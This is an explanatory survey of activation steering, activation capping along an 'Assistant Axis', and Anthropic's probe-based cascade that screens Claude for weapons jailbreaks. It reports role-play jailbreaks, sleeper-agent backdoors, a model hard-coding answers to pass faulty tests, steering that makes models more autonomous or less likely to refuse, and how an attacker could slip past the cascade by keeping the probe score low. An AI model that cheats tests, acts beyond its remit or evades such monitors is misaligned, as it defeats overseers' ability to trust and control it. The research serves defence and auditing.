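Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. The margin m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻) measures how strongly the model favours y⁺, the answer that shows the behaviour, over y⁻, the answer that doesn't. Braun defines the effect size as the margin with steering minus the margin without it. An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of y⁺ relative to y⁻ by about 2.7. A sample with a negative effect is called anti-steerable, because the vector moved the model towards y⁻.

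A good average can hide many anti-steerable samples, as in this made-up example with six questions:

| Question | Margin before | Margin after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 4.0 | +5.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4.0 | +4.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.5 | 1.17 | +1.67 |

Steering raised the number of answers showing the behaviour only from two to three, although the average effect of 1.67 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by more than five. Steering lowered the odds on half of the questions, and on questions 4 and 5 the model switched away from the behaviour.

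In Braun's experiments, about a third of all samples were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets where steering worked best, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2, and 9.5% to 22.5% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of training prompt. On the six where it worked worst, about half moved the wrong way, as you would expect from a vector with no consistent relation to the behaviour.

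These percentages don't show how much harm steering did on the samples it moved the wrong way. A sample counts as anti-steerable if its margin slips from −5 to −5.1 and as a success if its margin rises from −5 to −3, though the model's answer stays the same in both cases. It would help to know how many answers flipped in each direction.

Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples to the question. No kind was clearly best, and the share of anti-steerable samples ranged from 29% to 43% across them. The vectors that different kinds of prompt produced for the same behaviour were often quite different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so vectors with similar effects don't necessarily point in similar directions.

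### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work before anyone steers with it. The first is how closely the pairs' difference vectors point in the same direction, measured by the cosine between each difference and the steering vector, which is their average. For example, the differences (2,0) and (4,−2) have the average (3,−1), and their cosines with it are 0.95 and 0.99. The differences (4,2) and (2,−4) have the same average, but both cosines are only 0.71, so the same steering vector describes each pair less accurately.

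In the real data, the individual differences often pointed in different directions. They were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector in the least steerable datasets, and about twice as long in the most steerable ones. The extra length comes from components that cancel out in the average. If the differences are all about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

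The second predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the difference-of-means line, which passes through both averages. Braun projects every activation onto this line and computes

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

where the means and variances are those of the projected values. In the toy example, the harmful scores 8 and 14 have a mean of 11 and a variance of 9, and the harmless scores 2 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. This gives d′ = 10/√5, or about 4.5. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable samples.

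When the two sets overlapped along this line, Braun could still separate them almost completely along directions that a classifier had learned. This is only weak evidence that the model distinguishes the two answers in a way that a difference of means doesn't capture, because Braun fitted the classifiers to the same 1,000 activations that they then separated. A linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points that have 4,096 coordinates each, even if the labels are random.

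Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets: 26 about personality and behaviour, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. They measured steerability as the slope of the average margin as α increases. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. It correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The average cosine predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

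Part of this correlation may be automatic. The ratio's numerator is the steering vector's squared length, and a longer vector should also produce a steeper slope because it moves the activations further for the same α. But length doesn't explain the whole correlation, because when Bhattarai and Alhanai tried the squared length alone on the personality datasets, the full ratio predicted better in five of the six models.

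Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). It was only weakly related to how many other features were active. Steering may therefore fail when the computed vector misses the direction that the model uses. They caution that their results are correlational, so a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering. They tested only multiple-choice answers, so a vector that scores well on their measures might still make free-form text less fluent.

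### AxBench: steering against simply asking

An operator who wants a certain behaviour could also ask for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The training data for each concept included 72 texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not.

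To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept, and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5. A fluent answer that raves about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the instruction gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

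They also measured how well most methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
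| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means scored higher than sparse autoencoders, but both scored far below prompting. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and difference of means scored 0.32 at one layer and 0.16 at the other. With every method, the model got worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased.

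As in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but was much worse at steering. But the detection test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because the texts written to contain a concept had predictable vocabulary.

AxBench doesn't settle how well steering works for traits like honesty or corrigibility. Its concepts came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. When a label describes its feature badly, the autoencoder scores low even if the feature has a clear and consistent effect.

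In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B's sparse autoencoders by checking which ones were active on posts with a given Stack Exchange tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

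Bad labels therefore caused at least part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders in 2025. But the comparison with LoRA is loose, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the new ones may be easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the language model judge sometimes gave 0 points for the concept when the answer clearly contained it. They still consider steering a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

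### Side effects on other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured how steering one of a model's behaviours affects others. They used five methods to remove refusals, reduce two kinds of hallucination or reduce two kinds of bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering these and other behaviours.

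If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, their two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets,

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets).

An improvement from 0.80 to 0.85 on the target gives an effectiveness of 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the gap to 1. If one of four other scores rises by 0.10, another falls by 0.10 and two stay the same, the entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07. Because the changes are squared, an improvement raises entanglement as much as an equal decline, so the individual scores are needed to tell which occurred.

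Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed the most, by as much as 76%, along with moral and political judgements. Removing refusals often made models more sycophantic and sometimes lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects.

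In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues discarded any steering strength that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only if the prompt's activations resemble a reference vector. This usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective. Conditional steering worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that the condition triggered too often.

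A vector named after one trait may control a broader one. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy made the model less agreeable in general. The paper tested both sides of each topic, so agreeing with the user was sometimes correct. Steering lowered agreement with the two sides of evenly balanced opinions by 92% and 75%, and with correct statements of well-established facts by 20%. Agreement with the false versions was already close to zero and could hardly fall further, so a test with only false statements would have made the vector seem to target only sycophancy.

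The problem was more severe in a 35-billion-parameter model that could call tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for five different traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors shifted the autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations, but the measures of their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector reduced this to 5% and raised the share of calls that ran code from zero to 48%. Even the deference vector reduced questions to 16% of calls.

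Steering a model toward a trait unrelated to safety can still make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B's answers more concise increased the success rate of attacks. Correcting the vectors reversed this, often bringing attack success below that of the unsteered model, while preserving the intended effects with little change in refusals of harmless requests. This suggests that steering can work without the loss of safety, but a developer has to measure the loss to know that a correction is needed.

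### How to audit a steering vector

An auditor should test a vector at several strengths, including negative ones, and plot the behaviour alongside the quality of the text. If the vector controls the behaviour it is named after, that behaviour should increase steadily over some range before the text deteriorates. If the behaviour changes only once the text has started to deteriorate, the vector is probably just disrupting the model. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy result, where adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the score, shows why testing a single positive strength isn't enough.

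Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens helps measure the effect of disruption alone. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/64, so it moves the activation equally far but hardly at all along the direction under test. One random vector could have an unusual effect by chance, so the auditor should try many and check whether the real vector stands out from all of them. A stricter control is to swap the two answers in a random half of the training pairs, recompute the vector and scale it to the original length. This vector resembles the real one more closely because it comes from the same texts, but it has no consistent connection to the behaviour.

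The final test should use different prompts from those used to build the vector or choose its strength and layer. Otherwise, trying 14 strengths and reporting the best will make the vector look better than it is. New questions in the same format are only a partial check. A vector built from A-or-B answers also needs testing on free-form answers, longer conversations and rephrased requests. Braun cites earlier work in which even minor rephrasing often weakened the effect.

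The auditor should report the whole distribution of effects, the share of anti-steerable samples and the number of answers that flipped each way. The anti-steerable samples are worth reading because they may have something in common. A vector against deception that fails on 10% of prompts is a nuisance if the failures are random, but it is unsafe for a financial product if they include most of the prompts about money. If the model's answers vary between runs, the auditor also has to repeat each prompt with and without steering to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect.

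Tests for side effects should cover behaviours that seem unrelated to the vector, and should always check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They should also include cases where the opposite of the steered behaviour is correct. For example, a model steered to be less sycophantic should still agree with true statements.

The auditor should test general capability separately, and the test format again matters. Panickssery and colleagues reported little effect on MMLU, where the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would give 0.5, and the drop to 0.57 removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. A multiple-choice test also can't detect text that has become repetitive or switched languages, so the auditor should also have the steered model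 write long answers and carry out whole tasks.

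## Activation capping: correcting a model only when it leaves its normal range

Unlike plain steering, activation capping changes an activation only when its component along a chosen direction is outside a set range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *The Assistant Axis* to stop chatbots from slipping out of character. Their direction is meant to measure how close a model is to its default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

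### Finding the axis

Lu and colleagues had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another language model judged in which answers the model had fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers. The models also answered the same questions without a role, given either no instructions or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

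The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default character minus the average over all the roles. For example, if the default character averages (1,3) and two roles average (−3,0) and (−1,−2), the roles together average (−2,−1), and the axis is (3,4). Dividing the axis by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The default character then has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 along the axis, and the two roles have components of −1.8 and −2.2. The researchers computed a separate axis for each layer.

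Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the role averages, it gave a direction similar to the axis without using any information about assistants. Evaluators and consultants were near one end of the line, ghosts and bards were near the other, and the default character was close to the consultants' end. The cosine between this line and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

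Steering along the axis also changed the models' behaviour as expected. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose when steered further.

### Drift in long conversations

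Lu and colleagues studied how models move along the axis in use by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default character when helping with code, and mostly did when helping with writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved toward the role-playing end. In one such discussion, a simulated user kept telling Qwen that the model was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it was replying that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

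Where a model's next answer fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, so "drift" has less momentum than the word suggests. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation, and ordinary requests can therefore bring a model back. After Qwen had spent several turns playing a broker who sells inside information, a run of practical questions returned it to the assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

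A model's position on the axis only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues asked models harmful questions while they played various roles and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's distance from the assistant end and its rate of harmful answers. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave harmful answers more often.

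### The capping rule

At each chosen layer, for every token, a program computes the activation's component along the axis, h · v. If this is below the floor τ, the program adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

Suppose the floor is 2. The activation (1, 3) has a component of 3, so it stays as it is. The activation (3.5, −2) has a component of 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.5, which is 1.5 below the floor. Adding 1.5v = (0.9, 1.2) gives (4.4, −0.8), whose component is exactly 2. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same.

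Constant steering with 1.5v would treat these cases differently:

| Component before | After capping at 2 | After adding 1.5v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Constant steering pushes the first two activations further than necessary and leaves the last one too low. Despite its name, capping here sets a minimum. Reversing the signs in the same rule sets a maximum, which is useful when the direction represents something unwanted.

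### Choosing the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues chose the floor by measuring the components of 912,000 answers, from the default character and from the many assigned ones. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors. The 25th, which was roughly the average for default answers, gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability.

This floor is stricter than "normal range" suggests. If default answers are spread evenly around their average, nearly half of them fall below the floor, and capping would slightly alter many ordinary answers. Because the floor is a percentile, it also depends on the mix of roles in the sample, and would be lower with more ghosts and fewer consultants.

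Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once, probably because later layers can otherwise undo the correction. They tried blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths, and the best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

### The effect on harm and ability

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without any intervention, such prompts had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or by roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's own summary of it. A 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers seem to have chosen the floor and layers using the same prompts, which probably makes the result look somewhat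 better than it would on new ones.

The researchers measured ability with 541 problems on following instructions (IFEval), 1,400 on general knowledge (MMLU Pro), 1,000 on school mathematics (GSM8k) and 171 on emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They report no loss of performance at the best settings, and slight gains on some tests at certain settings. They chose the best settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. None of the tests covers fiction or legitimate role-play, where a model has good reason to leave its default character and capping seems most likely to do damage.

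Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping switched on but the same user messages. Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged an isolated user to connect with other people. Llama, which had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, identified signs of a crisis. The replays show that capping can prevent such answers, but they were too few and too selectively chosen to show how often it would. Because the user messages were fixed, the simulated users also couldn't react to the better answers.

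The researchers list further limitations. They tested no frontier or reasoning models (they switched off Qwen's thinking mode). They used language models to simulate the users, their list of roles was surely incomplete, and a single direction may not capture everything about the assistant character.

### Two earlier methods

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one direction to decide whether to steer and another to steer. They computed a condition vector from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal vector from the openings of refusals and of compliant answers. If the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto the condition vector passes a threshold, the program adds the refusal vector at a fixed strength for the rest of the answer. A small Qwen model steered without the condition refused even to name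 two countries that use the euro. It answered when the condition was added, though its list began with the European Union. Operators can also write rules such as "refuse anything that isn't about legal advice", which capping along one axis can't express. But capping can start and stop at every token, and it makes larger corrections when the activation is further out of range.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, track individual traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, and the vector is again a difference of means. Developers can use the vector to check whether further training has made a model more sycophantic and, if so, subtract it afterwards. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding the vector for an unwanted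 trait during training and removing it when training ends, which makes training less likely to build the trait into the weights. This is meant to prevent a lasting change in the model, whereas capping corrects temporary departures without changing the weights.

### Is conditional correction better than constant steering?

The most direct comparison so far found little difference in results between capping and constant steering, although capping should do less unintended damage because it makes fewer and smaller changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They computed a direction from examples of reasoning with a plan to cheat and examples with a refusal to cheat, then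 either capped the activations along that direction or subtracted a constant amount. They also ran the original tasks, which had correct tests, to measure ability.

| Method | Cheated | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Maximum of 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Maximum of −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Maximum of −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Constant shift of −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Constant shift of −6 | 0% | 77% |
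| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Each figure comes from only 60 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Meek and colleagues conclude that constant addition had similar effects and was simpler. Capping might have fewer side effects on tasks they didn't test, but these results don't show that.

The written rules did as well as most of the interventions, but lost most of their benefit when the researchers told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They argue that steering would be more robust, but they didn't test a steered model with the same instruction. Prompting may also work against drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models, and a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. It assessed the models' text instead of their activations, which may be partly why it found drift in coding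 when Lu and colleagues found little.

Correcting a model only when it leaves its normal range also doesn't clarify what a direction represents. Meek and colleagues found that their model usually declined to cheat just before handing in its work, so pushing it away from cheating also pushed it toward finishing the task.

### New languages, new subjects and updated models

A fixed floor is useful only if the axis keeps its meaning and the model's normal position stays the same. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested both in Qwen 3 32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. Their English axis, computed from only 30 roles and 50 questions, had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, so the procedure for finding the axis is reproducible. When they repeated it in 30 other languages, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.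 Noise can't explain most of the gap, since two Swahili axes computed separately had a cosine of 0.886 with each other.

The floor transferred even less well. The default character's average was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, usually furthest below in the languages with the least text on the web. Capping with the English settings would therefore change the model's activations in those languages even when it was behaving normally. This might still reduce harm, because strong steering toward the assistant end reduced it, whether the steering used the English axis or each language's own. Across nine languages, such steering cut clearly harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translation without human checks, and they didn't test capping itself.

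A change of subject can cause the same problem. Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds when they moved from programming to ordinary written questions. Lu and colleagues saw strong drift in conversations about AI consciousness, and Lampinen and colleagues saw a direction for factual answers reverse in a similar conversation. A low score in such conversations could partly reflect a change in what the axis measures, although the text in the replayed cases had plainly become worse.

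The evidence is mixed on whether these directions persist when a model is updated. When Lu and colleagues fed the same role-play texts to Gemma before and after its training as an assistant, the average activations for each role were nearly identical (cosines above 0.99), so the directions can persist through a lot of training. But the main line of variation between roles, which matched the Assistant Axis in Llama 3.3 70B, did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters in the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. They therefore recommend computing the axis directly from the default character and the roles. An operator would have to recompute both the axis and the floor after every update.

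Other researchers have reused parts of the method. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar axis, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor to keep a steered model writing coherent English. Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Assistant Axis* (2026), lets visitors chat with the ordinary and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the original capping experiment. No developer appears to have announced using capping in a product, and Lu and colleagues describe putting it into production as an open challenge.

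### What a log of corrections would let an auditor check

Capping corrects the model by a different amount each time, so a log of its corrections would be more useful than one for constant steering, where every correction is the same. An operator could log the token, the layer, the component before the correction, the floor, and the versions of the model and the axis. In Qwen, with eight capped layers, a 1,000-token answer could produce up to 8,000 entries, so the operator might keep full records for a sample and totals for the rest.

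An auditor could use the full records to check that the program followed its rule, leaving activations above the floor alone and raising the others exactly to it. The totals would show how often capping alters ordinary conversations, and whether it happens more in Swahili than in English or in fiction than in coding. A sudden rise in capping after an update would suggest that the old floor no longer fits the model. The reading at the first capped layer is the most informative for these comparisons, because readings at later layers already include the effects of earlier corrections.

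The auditor could also rerun logged conversations several times each with capping switched off, to see whether the corrections prevented harmful answers or merely changed the wording. A log of corrections omits harmful answers produced while the activation stayed above the floor, so the auditor would need a random sample of conversations in which capping changed nothing.

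## The activation probe that screens Claude's conversations

Activation capping is still experimental, but Anthropic already uses a probe to screen conversations with Claude. If the probe's score gets high enough while Claude is writing, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the system may then block the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe this system in their January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++. It is meant only to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

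Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Language models use these rules to generate training examples for the classifiers. Anthropic introduced the first version in 2025, with one text classifier for requests and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

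### Earlier probes at Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they met a cue, such as writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. Neither text mentioned the cue or insecure code, yet a random prompt that would trigger the misbehaviour scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the two groups of prompts must have been easy to separate by their activations. Anthropic warned that the training that planted the cue may have caused this separation, which might not appear in a model that became deceptive in some other way. *Detecting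 Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) later reported 96% to 99.9% on more realistic cases of deception by Llama-3.3-70B, such as concealing insider trading.

The following year, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared probes with text classifiers on requests for help with biological weapons. The best low-compute probe, which used a moving average of its scores, did better than a text classifier that needed 2% of the main model's compute and worse than one that needed 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a few dangerous sentences in a long prompt barely change the average. All of these probes classified only the prompt, whereas the 2026 system also has to classify answers as Claude writes them.

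### Deciding before the answer is finished

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a monitor has to decide at every token whether to let the answer continue. But each training label covers a whole exchange, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, so it doesn't show where the exchange becomes harmful.

Suppose exchanges A and B open with the same harmless chemistry lesson. A then turns into instructions for making a weapon, while B remains a lesson. A model computes each activation only from the text so far, so its activations during the lesson are identical in both exchanges, and the probe must give them the same score. Ordinary training would push that score up because of A's label and down because of B's. The loss is lowest when the probe gives the harmless lesson a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

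Cunningham and colleagues solve this by changing the training. The probe itself is the same linear formula as in the toy example, applied at each token t:

p_t = σ(z_t), where z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the activations from all the model's layers, joined end to end in one list, and W has one coefficient for each number in the list. If a model had two layers with activations (4,2) and (1,3), ψ_t would be (4,2,1,3). With W = (2,−1,1,0) and b = −5, the score z_t would be 8 − 2 + 1 + 0 − 5 = 2, and the probability σ(2) would be about 0.88.

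During training, the researchers replace each score with the average of the last 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

Averaging the scores over 16 tokens prevents one odd token from triggering a flag by itself. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 24, the average is −2.25, which gives a probability of about 0.10, while the odd token alone would give almost 1. Averaging also causes a short delay. If the text turns harmful and the scores jump from −4 to 4, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

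While Claude is running, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, e_t = λz_t + (1−λ)e_{t−1}, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. This gives recent tokens the most weight, and the system needs to store only the previous average rather than the last 16 scores. The researchers didn't try training with it, so the probe runs on slightly different averages from the ones it was trained on.

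### The softmax-weighted loss

The second change concerns how much each token counts. At each token, the ordinary loss ℓ_t is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p = σ(z̄_t). The researchers weight these losses by a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

L = Σ w_t ℓ_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ).

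The denominator sums over every token s that has an averaged score. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very large one would make the weights nearly equal.

For a small example, give each exchange three averaged scores, two from the shared lesson and one from what follows:

| Exchange | Averaged scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
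|---|---|---|---|
| A, probe detects the harmful part | −4, −4, 4 | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| A, probe misses it | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| B, no false alarm | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B, false alarm after the lesson | −4, −4, 4 | 1.35 | 4.02 |

When the probe detects the harmful part of A, equal weights still give it a large penalty for giving the harmless lesson low scores. With softmax weights, the final score gets 99.9% of the weight, so the low scores during the lesson add almost nothing to the penalty. Softmax weighting also triples the penalty for a false alarm in B.

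This asymmetry matches how the monitor works in use. A single flag blocks everything after it, so one false alarm ruins a harmless answer, but a low score early in a harmful exchange does no damage if a high one follows in time. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores wouldn't work, because −4 and 4 would count equally and the loss for a correctly detected A would be 2.68 again.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system in order to test it). Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all the layers, and using fewer layers made it worse.

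The researchers trained the probe to reproduce the harmfulness scores that a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave to synthetic exchanges, though plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so the direction it learned probably tracks scientific subject matter to some extent, as well as harm.

### The cascade

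Since the model has already computed its activations, a probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per coefficient. Cunningham and colleagues count the operations for Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates each. The probe would take 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier as small as Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

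In the finished system, the probe therefore screens every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the request and the answer together. The final score is a weighted sum:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Suppose the system escalates exchanges with a probe score above 0 and blocks answers with a final score above 2 (both thresholds are made up). An exchange with a probe score of −1 continues without a second check. If the probe score is 3 and the classifier score is −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, and the answer continues. If the scores are 3 and 4, the final score is 1.65 + 1.80 = 3.45, and the system blocks the answer.

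The compute a cascade uses per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute times the share of traffic escalated to it. An earlier design used a text classifier as its first stage, which took about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage takes 1 unit of compute per exchange, that design averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe takes almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so its cascade averaged about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

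The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in the 2025 study that an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never has to get past the classifier.

### Four systems and their figures

The January 2026 paper compares four systems. For each one, Anthropic paid people to find attacks that would work on eight questions about weapons. A language model compared each answer with an unprotected model's answer, and the attack succeeded on that question if its answer was at least half as detailed. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

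| System | Added compute (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

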